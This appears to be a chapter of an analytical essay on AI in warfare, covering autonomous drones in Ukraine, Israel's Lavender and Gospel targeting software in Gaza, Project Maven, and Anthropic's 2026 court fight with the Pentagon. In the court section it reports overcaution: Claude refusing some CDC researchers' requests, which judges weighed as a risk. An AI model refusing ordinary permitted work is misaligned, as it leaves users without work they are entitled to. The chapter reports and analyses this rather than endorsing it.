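Guidance modules would save money even if the gain in hit rate were much smaller. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells one for $50 to $100, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). If the drone itself costs $500 and the hit rate is 15 per cent, each hit takes 6.7 drones on average and costs about $3,300. With a $75 module and a hit rate of 75 per cent, each hit costs about $770. If the module only doubled the hit rate to 30 per cent, each hit would cost about $1,900.

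However, the pilot loses the chance to change his mind. The Hornet is an American drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply lines. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), an article based largely on Russian studies of wreckage, reports that the drone can lock on to a target from 300 to 500 metres away and dive at up to 200 kilometres an hour. At that speed the dive lasts between five and nine seconds. If the link has failed and an ambulance pulls up beside the target, nobody can call off the attack. Gunners have always had this problem, and for longer, because an artillery shell can be in the air for a minute.

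### Searching an area and choosing a target

Other software takes control of the drone before anyone has seen a target. The drone flies to an area and attacks something its neural network recognises, such as a truck, a tank or a person. In March 2025 CSIS found no drones on the Ukrainian battlefield that could find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. Later reports, including one about an event before March 2025, have made that finding out of date.

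The earlier event is a Ukrainian test that became public in June 2026. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist that quadcopters had flown to the front and switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which they were to find and attack any target in a set area. Piloted drones sent afterwards found a "couple" of dead Russian soldiers, the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported. Kokhanovskyi said the test took place about two years earlier, according to another Ukrainian news site, Головне в Україні (2026). If he is right, these may be the first known deaths from an AI weapon that chose its own targets. But the account depends on the word of Kokhanovskyi, who sells drones, and he inferred the cause of death from what the piloted drones found.

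On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Wrecks of other Molniyas from attacks on the city had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. They also contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars.

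The missing antennas prove only that nobody was steering the drone. It could have flown to a fixed point, as cruise missiles have done for decades, using the pictures of the terrain stored on its computer. The unencrypted code was better evidence that the drone selected its own target. Ukrainian experts said the code included the kinds of object that the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. They believe that an operator sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then picked out a target there, such as a propane tank.

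All of this evidence comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other wrecks with the computer inside, but the newspaper's article did not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The evidence is still far stronger than in the Libyan case, because several specialists examined the software as well as the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* calls it the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians, and Bondar described it similarly.

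According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded there, so the deaths don't seem to have resulted from mistaken identity. An operator had chosen a petrol station in a city, which put civilians in danger whichever of the station's tanks the software picked. That choice also makes the drone hard to classify. Under the American directive, someone could argue that the drone was only semi-autonomous because the operator had selected the station's tanks as a group, like the officer who sends a missile at a column of six tanks. The drone fits the ICRC's definition more easily, because the software matched the camera's images to a target profile and nobody approved the result.

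Ukrainian officials say that Russia has tested such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. A year earlier, Ukraine's military intelligence agency had described another Russian drone, the V2U, as able to search for and select targets by itself. In August 2026 the agency reported finding an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer in a new cruise missile, the S-71M. Nvidia told The New York Times that it does not sell the computer in Russia but cannot track every resold unit. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, says that Ukraine is running its own tests in occupied Crimea with drones that select targets independently. Nobody had reported any deaths from those tests by late August.

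### Who chooses the Hornet's targets?

Accounts differ on whether the Hornet drone chooses its own targets. Shumlianskyi writes that its software marks possible targets on a screen and that the operator decides which to attack. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War told France 24 that the drone can select a truck or an armoured vehicle without any connection to its pilot, though he added that the exact role of AI is unclear. Modern Ghana carries the France 24 article as *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). The manufacturer, Perennial Autonomy, declined to comment on the system, and the Ukrainian army did not answer France 24's questions.

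Both accounts may be correct. An operator could choose the target while the link works and leave the choice to the software if the link fails. Enemy jamming would then take the operator out of the loop. Shumlianskyi also mentions cases of a Hornet switching targets and attacking infantry. He suggests that infantry may be on its list of priority targets, but an operator could also have made the switch.

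Ukraine has received far more of the same company's smaller drone, the Bumblebee, whose software identifies targets for a person to choose from. *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that the drone was "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous".

### How many drones, and how well they work

No army publishes the share of its drones that carry such software, so the available figures come from officials, unnamed sources and outside analysts. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a claim by Fedorov that covers drones of every kind, most of which may have no AI. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) relies on an unnamed defence source. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, gives a count of strikes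 that analysts assessed.

| What the figure covers | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of battlefield strikes by drones of any kind, 2026 | Over 95% | Fedorov, in Thomas |
| Drones with AI that Ukraine bought in 2024 | 10,000, when it made about 2 million drones | CSIS, in The Decoder |
| Bumblebees sent to Ukraine by April 2026 | Tens of thousands | Source close to the maker, in Rozouvan |
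| Hornets used in the three months to September 2026 | Over 10,000, most with AI guidance and targeting | Defence source, in Rozouvan |
| Medium-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles, May 2026 | 130 | Analysts, in RSIS |
| Price of a Hornet | Under €5,000, or $6,000 | Shumlianskyi; Modern Ghana |
| Hornet success rate | Over 80% | Russian Telegram channel, in Modern Ghana |

The Bumblebee and Hornet figures suggest that the number of drones with AI has grown severalfold since 2024. They don't show how many chose their own targets, since "AI guidance and targeting" could mean that the software found the target or that it followed one the operator had marked. Reports of "autonomous" drones can be even vaguer. A Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones reaching Russia fly autonomously, but he meant that they follow a preprogrammed route.

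Nobody outside the two armies can check the success rate. If Ukraine used 10,000 Hornets in three months and 80 per cent succeeded, they would have made more than 2,600 hits a month, but analysts assessed 130 strikes in May. Ukraine may have used fewer Hornets that month, many of them hit other targets, and analysts mainly see the strikes that someone films and publishes. Commanders told NV, a Ukrainian magazine, that the Hornet had multiplied successful strikes tenfold in some areas, which may be true, but they were comparing it with whatever each area had before.

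### The case for autonomy, and the objections

Ukrainian commanders have strong reasons to want more autonomy in their drones. Jamming wastes many drones that lack it, and a drone that loses its link may come down anywhere. Fedorov calls autonomous weapons the new nuclear weapons and says they will protect the countries that have them. Večernji list's *Budućnost ratovanja*, a Croatian newspaper article about his ideas, describes a scenario in which a thousand operators control 100,000 FPV drones to stop an invasion. If each operator's 100 drones all reached their targets within the same minute, the operator would have an average of 0.6 seconds to consider each attack.

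Kallenborn repeated Sharkey's objection about misidentification in 2021, in Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*. Trucks are easier to recognise than people, but civilians drive them too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that software recognises 95 per cent of army trucks and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian trucks for army ones. If 900 of every 1,000 trucks on a road belong to the army, it would mark 855 army trucks and five civilian ones as targets. If only 100 do, it would mark 95 army trucks and 45 civilian ones, so about a third of its targets would be civilian. Using the same software could therefore be acceptable near the front but unlawful on a highway outside Mariupol, and a drone with a range of more than 100 kilometres can reach both.

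Russian state media already accuse the Hornet of such mistakes. Фещук (2026) reports in *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* that Hornets aim at buses full of civilians. But in her quotes, the drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin says only that they could hit a bus, and gives no example.

Some people who work with these weapons share the concern. One specialist said in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) that an error on a 200-kilometre flight could cause a drone to attack civilians or its own side's troops, and that operators would remain necessary for years. But a person at the controls offers limited protection. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone pilots in the Kherson region had deliberately attacked civilians whom they could see on their screens.

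International humanitarian law protects anyone who is out of the fight, including soldiers who surrender, and the ICRC warned in 2021 that autonomous weapons might harm such people. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry, and that the Russians there had surrendered. The Decoder points out that people had steered the robots in a similar operation in 2024. If people also steered them this time, an operator could have seen the soldiers surrendering and held fire.

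Engineers could train a network to recognise raised hands or a white cloth as signs of surrender. But soldiers who knew this could raise their hands until the drone had passed and then pick up their rifles. A human pilot might also be deceived, but he could keep the camera on them and see what they did next.

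## Target lists made by software in Gaza

After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) bombed Gaza faster than in any earlier war there. By mid-December it had struck more than 22,000 targets and said that artificial intelligence was helping to select many of them, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). One program, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), proposes buildings as targets. Another, Lavender, is said to score people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers approved the strikes, but one of them later said he spent about 20 seconds on each name. The IDF replied that its rules require an analyst to examine every target.

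### Buildings and people

The Gospel is a program that combines several kinds of data to suggest buildings that an armed group may be using. RUSI, a defence institute in London, says the data include drone footage, intercepted communications and records of people's movements. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the program produced 100 a day after the army began using it in 2021. His remarks appear in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a 2023 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, who interviewed seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence.

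The IDF attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or about 430 a day, compared with 100 to 120 a day in the 2014 war. At the rate Kochavi gave, the software would have supplied only 3,500 of them. Either the software had become much faster since 2021, or the army took most of its targets from files it already had.

An officer in the unit that prepares targets told +972 Magazine that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". The US Air Force had similarly judged its work in Laos by counting trucks. People also decided which kinds of building the software should look for. One kind was the "power target", a tower block or public building. The magazine's sources said the army attacks these so that frightened civilians will put pressure on Hamas. The IDF's spokesman classed 1,329 of the first 2,687 targets as power targets.

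Lavender reportedly gives almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes it uses a method called positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers give the program data on people the army already considers militants, and data on everyone else that isn't labelled as militant or civilian. The program finds the characteristics that set the known militants apart, then searches for them in the rest of the population. Officers choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it can become a target.

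A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives examples of suspicious characteristics, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. These may be useful clues in peacetime, but bombing also drives civilians from their homes, and families borrow phones to replace ones they have lost.

### From a score to an air strike

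The most detailed account of how officers used Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). It is based on the journalist Yuval Abraham's interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) uses the same six interviews, which Abraham shared before publication, so it does not confirm them independently. The table is based on the officers' description of attacks on junior militants early in the war.

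| Step | What the software did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Lavender scored the residents of Gaza | Officers supplied the examples of known militants and set the threshold |
| Approving the name | Nothing | An officer checked that the suspect was a man |
| Finding him | A program called "Where's Daddy?" tracked him and sent an alert when he entered his family's home | An officer marked the house for bombing |
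| Estimating civilian deaths | Software estimated how many people lived there | Officers compared the estimate with a fixed limit |
| Bombing | Nothing that the officers described | Officers chose the bomb, usually an unguided one, and an aircrew dropped it |

Four of the six said that Lavender had at one stage marked about 37,000 people. By their account, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the evidence behind each name. One officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

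The remaining check took seconds because the officer only had to confirm that the suspect had a man's voice. Hamas's military wing has no women, so a woman's voice meant a mistake. But according to B., Lavender's most common mistake was following a phone that the militant had given to his son, his brother or another man, which the check could not catch.

Two officers said that they were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. The army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths in an attack on a senior commander. If Lavender had misidentified the target, he was a civilian too, like the others in the house.

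Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told The Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but that no army could set a tolerable number for a whole category of targets. Peter Gersten, an American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State, said in 2021 that his limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero.

The officers said the estimate of how many civilians were in a house was also unreliable. Human Rights Watch found data that the IDF had put online, apparently by accident. The data seemed to come from systems for tracking evacuation and predicting civilian harm, and it divided Gaza into 620 blocks with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census.

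Averages of this kind can mislead even when the total is right. Suppose a block has 100 houses with ten civilians in each, and half of the people have left. Software that spreads the rest evenly will estimate five in every house. But families tend to leave or stay together, so about 50 houses are empty and 50 still hold ten people. Under a limit of five civilians, an officer could approve a strike on any of the houses. Since the army waited for the suspect to come home, it would mostly hit the houses that were still full.

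The six officers disagree about the timing. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists after about two weeks, and that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking programs some weeks after that. The officers may have served in different units, but their disagreement makes it hard to know how many strikes followed the procedure in the table.

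### The IDF's answer

The IDF responded in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), and at greater length on its own website. The IDF describes Lavender as "simply a database" that combines information from different intelligence sources about members of armed groups, and says that a person's presence in it does not make him a lawful target.

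According to IDF (2024), a website article the army last updated in October 2026, three people have to agree before a strike. An analyst identifies the target from the evidence, an intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to attack. The IDF says that neither Lavender nor the Gospel may be the sole basis for choosing a target. It also says the commander must assess expected civilian harm for each strike separately, which would rule out fixed limits of 15 or 20 civilian deaths. The IDF "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

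Much of this reply describes what the rules require rather than what officers did. It and the six officers' accounts could both be accurate if commanders relaxed the rules in the first weeks, or if officers ignored them.

The IDF told The Guardian that it does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. This is harder to accept than its other denials, because in a lecture in February 2023 the head of data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which the army had first used in 2021. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. Human Rights Watch thinks this tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. If the denial is true, either the tool was a different program or the IDF has since stopped using it. The lecturer did support the IDF on another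 point, stressing that people make the final decisions.

### How many names were wrong?

If the officers were right that the list held 37,000 names and that 10 per cent were wrong, it wrongly included about 3,700 people.

This is an estimate of people on a list, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. It also assumes the sample was typical of the whole list. Even with a fair sample, if the staff checked 300 names, the true error rate could easily have been anywhere from 6.5 to 13.5 per cent by chance, or 2,400 to 5,000 people.

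A larger problem is that the list kept changing. B. said that on days without enough targets the army lowered the threshold, and the program began to list police officers and civil defence workers. People with lower scores are more likely to be listed by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff sampled the list when it had 20,000 names, and that a lower threshold added 17,000 more, of which 30 per cent were wrong. The list would then contain 7,100 mistakes (2,000 plus 5,100), almost twice the simple estimate.

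The sum also depends on what the staff counted as correct. They checked for affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and employed both police and fighters. An officer who had worked with Lavender's engineers said they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained the program partly on data from civil defence workers. If the staff used the same loose definition, they would have counted such people as correctly identified.

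The Guardian gives the pre-war American and Israeli estimate of Hamas's military wing as 25,000 to 30,000 members. If 90 per cent of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were genuine fighters, the list contained 33,300 fighters, more than the estimate for all of Hamas. Lavender also looked for members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group that could account for the difference. But then the program must have found nearly every fighter in Gaza, including thousands of junior men whom, as B. admitted, Israel had not routinely tracked. It seems more likely that the estimates were too low, the definition of a fighter was too broad, or more than 10 per cent of the names were wrong.

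### Evidence since the first reports

The Washington Post published an investigation at the end of 2024. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, three people familiar with the systems said that Lavender scored each person's likelihood of belonging to an armed group, and that the results fed into the Gospel, which analysts could search. Their account supports +972 Magazine's report on the scoring, but they were also unnamed and might include some of the magazine's sources. The IDF told The Washington Post that "if anything, these tools have minimised collateral damage", in the version of the article carried by the NZ Herald.

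In August 2025 +972 Magazine reported on a classified IDF database that listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. Gaza's health ministry had counted some 53,000 deaths by then, which suggests that at least 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. The IDF disputed the figures, and the percentage would be lower if the database left out any fighters who were killed but not identified. The percentage is consistent with the officers' account of permissive limits on civilian deaths, but it covers every kind of attack over 19 months, so it cannot show how many people died because of Lavender. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the IDF had used any of these programs.

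Official inquiries have added little. In November 2024 a UN committee that investigates Israeli conduct in the occupied territories criticised the "minimal human oversight" of AI-assisted targeting, but Israel does not cooperate with it. The Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber, which is openly hostile to Israel, reported on a later +972 investigation in *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*. According to this account, the army had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, and no senior officer had stood trial. It also alleges that when a strike killed someone the software had marked, the army recorded that person as a terrorist. If that is true, the army's records cannot be used to identify Lavender's mistakes.

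Researchers have had to work from the same published material. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operation Swords of Iron*, an article in a Lithuanian military journal, credits the programs with transforming the "tempo and precision" of the campaign. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* finds that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully judge the reports without access to the systems. Sylvia (2025) likewise concludes that the IDF used AI to expand and speed up its targeting, not to refine it.

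Taylor Kate Woodcock, who researches international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a study of Lavender in June 2026. They discussed it that September in "Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system", an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org. According to the site's summary, they argue that such software leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law. Abraham and Rachel Szor had just shown *Naza*, a documentary in which soldiers describe the army's secret methods. The film adds testimony, but Abraham is also the journalist who broke the original story.

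### Approval in seconds

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, accepts that Lavender and the Gospel are decision-support systems and not autonomous weapons, because people decide separately whether to attack. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would therefore not cover them.

Critics reply that the distinction depends entirely on the person who approves the target. An officer who checks only for a man's voice knows hardly more about why the software chose this man than someone who releases a drone to hunt for people. The officer does have a name and could look up the evidence before anyone drops a bomb, but that doesn't help if he spends only 20 seconds on each name.

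The officers' account of how the checks shrank matches the experiments on automation bias. They said they examined the names for errors by the machine at first, but stopped once it seemed to be right most of the time. If the six officers are right, the army adopted as procedure a habit that people in the experiments had fallen into on their own.

Fuller checks would have been slow but possible. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At an hour each, 100 analysts would need 46 eight-hour days, and the unit that prepares targets has hundreds of staff. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that the lists could have been a useful starting point if the IDF had employed enough analysts to investigate every name and location. One of the six officers thought a junior militant did not justify the effort. He said that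 in war there is no time to build a case against every target, so an army has to accept the software's errors.

Another defence of Lavender came from B., who trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His reasoning is close to Ronald Arkin's argument that a robot feels no wish for revenge. But people, not Lavender, decided to treat every junior member of Hamas as a target, to bomb men at home with their families, and to accept 15 civilian deaths for each of them. They made those decisions in the weeks after 7 October, in an atmosphere that several of the officers called vengeful. The software let the army apply the decisions to tens of thousands of people, most of whom the army could not otherwise have named.

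A rule that a person must check every target, like the one American and Russian delegates removed from the Geneva draft, would not settle the dispute. An officer who listened for a man's voice could claim to have obeyed the rule unless it also specified what the person had to check.

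## Refusing military work, from Google in 2018 to Anthropic in 2026

People who build military technology sometimes try to limit its use by withholding their work. Norbert Wiener did this thirteen years before he warned about a learning machine in charge of a nuclear war. A scientist at an aircraft company working on guided missiles had asked him for a paper he wrote for the government during the Second World War. Wiener (1947) refused in *A Scientist Rebels*, an open letter in *The Atlantic Monthly*.

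He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had made it clear that "to provide scientific information is not a necessarily innocent act". He thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect civilians at home. That fear was reasonable for the nuclear missiles that followed, but too sweeping for guided missiles in general, since some, such as Patriot, have protected people on the ground by shooting down other missiles.

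Wiener did not expect to stop the project. He conceded that the company could get the paper elsewhere and that he could "only protest *pro forma*", but he was glad of the chance to raise the moral issue. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the American socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility". Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Call for Ethical Engagement* reports that Wiener then turned down Defense Department grants, and that in the 1950s two military-funded American laboratories, one of them at MIT, where he worked, took up cybernetics, the field he had founded.

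### Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to apply machine learning to drone video, because its drones recorded far more than its analysts could watch. Google joined later that year. The software drew labelled boxes around objects such as vehicles and people in each frame, so an analyst could go straight to the parts of a recording where something appeared. The analyst still had to work out what the people were doing, and other officers decided whether to attack them.

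Google described its contribution as "non-offensive". In the spring of 2018, more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, saying that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Managers had assured them that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The employees replied that once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. The employees had the better argument, because identifying a target is a step in an attack no matter who fires the weapon.

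About a dozen employees resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and published AI principles. In them it promised not to pursue weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to cause or directly facilitate injury to people. It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. But it said it would continue working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

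This was much less than the employees had asked for, and it might not even have excluded Maven. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of a program that labels trucks in a video is to save analysts' time, even if an air strike follows.

Other companies took over the work. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, became Maven's main contractor, and Amazon and Microsoft also supplied the project. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that Maven's software had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month.

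Google kept its list of forbidden uses until February 2025, when it deleted the promises on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law but does not rule out any kind of weapon. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to language models, starting with Google's Gemini.

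### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, sought military work but tried to set limits on it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the resulting dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations with Claude, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

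These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the armed forces asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance.

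Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might help an enemy sabotage American systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, because they implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

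Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later gave the court a much narrower reading, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal summary of the case.

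On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, described Anthropic in a memo as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two laws

The department had relied on two laws that required separate court challenges, so Anthropic sued in California and in Washington on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results. The table draws on Lin's order and on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), a guide for contractors.

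| | District court, California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | A procurement law for military systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must there be hostile intent? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted, in the court's view | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
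| Result | Anthropic won on most claims and got a permanent injunction | The department won by two votes to one |

The appeals court did not overturn Lin's ruling. Federal agencies in general may use Anthropic's products, but the Pentagon may remove Claude from its own systems and bar its contractors from using it in their work for the department. The judges had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

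The courts also considered different ways Claude might fail. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. Lin found undisputed evidence that it could not, because Claude does not change after delivery and Anthropic has no access to the copies on military systems. The appeals court thought that the training could cause trouble without any such access, because a model that has learned to refuse certain requests may refuse one during an operation.

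The majority had some evidence for this. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, describes a refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency as part of what persuaded the majority. Lin gave the incident less weight because the agency was using the commercial version of Claude, not the government version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to solve the problem.

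Tests before delivery can find many unwanted refusals in any supplier's model, but nobody can test every request an officer might make. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, which left only the government's distrust of the company. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the 2018 law also required malicious intent.

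On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question. The court had not decided by 20 November, when the designation that the appeals court had upheld and Lin's injunction against the other designation were both in place. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

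### What a maker knows

Amodei objected that present models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In a January email to Michael, he explained that the limits reflected what Anthropic knew about its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He wrote on 26 February that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Unlike the campaigners in Geneva, he did not want a ban. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, and he had offered to help the department make them more reliable.

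A maker knows things about a model that a buyer cannot easily find out, including what went into its training and where it failed in tests. David Parnas relied on similar expertise when he resigned from the missile defence panel in 1985. But the department knows far more than Anthropic about how it would use a weapon and what else might catch an error. It could argue that the realistic tests that Directive 3000.09 requires are a better guide than a supplier's opinion. However, it can waive the directive's senior review in an emergency, when commanders would be most tempted to use a weapon that was not ready.

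The argument about surveillance depends less on reliability. Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but he also thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency lawfully buys the location records of 100 million phones. An analyst who spent a minute on each phone's records would need more than 800 years of full-time work, so the agency can follow only a few people. A language model might process all the records in days without any change in the law. That possibility is a good reason for Congress to reconsider the law, but knowing how a model works does not give a company special authority to decide how much surveillance a country should allow.

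### Who decides what is lawful

According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), the department held that a military that has acquired a technology must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, without a private company dictating which operations the technology may support. This principle has democratic appeal because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a company that can forbid autonomous weapons might later try to forbid a war it dislikes.

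Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief in support of the department, made a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stressing the uncertainty for commanders when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Nobody could make such a call with a missile minutes away. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond the limits, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to particular military operations.

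The Pentagon said that it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the limits would have had little effect on its operations at the time. But the Pentagon objected to the precedent, and its intentions could change. In its targeting doctrine of April 2026, it anticipated that it might have to adopt completely autonomous systems.

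The department could also keep a promise to act lawfully while setting many of its own limits, because no treaty bans autonomous weapons and it can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without asking Congress. Amodei could therefore reasonably doubt that such a promise would keep a person in the loop.

The democratic argument best supports letting the department buy from another company. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose its supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. But the argument does not justify making military contractors stop using Claude for unrelated civilian work, as Hegseth had demanded in his announcement.

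### What the other laboratories accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Under the parts OpenAI published, the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since the department's directive does not require a person in the loop, this clause may exclude very little.

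OpenAI also said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software around them. The cloud requirement is a real technical limit, because a drone with a jammed radio cannot reach a model in a data centre. But the model could still direct many drones whose radios worked. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone.

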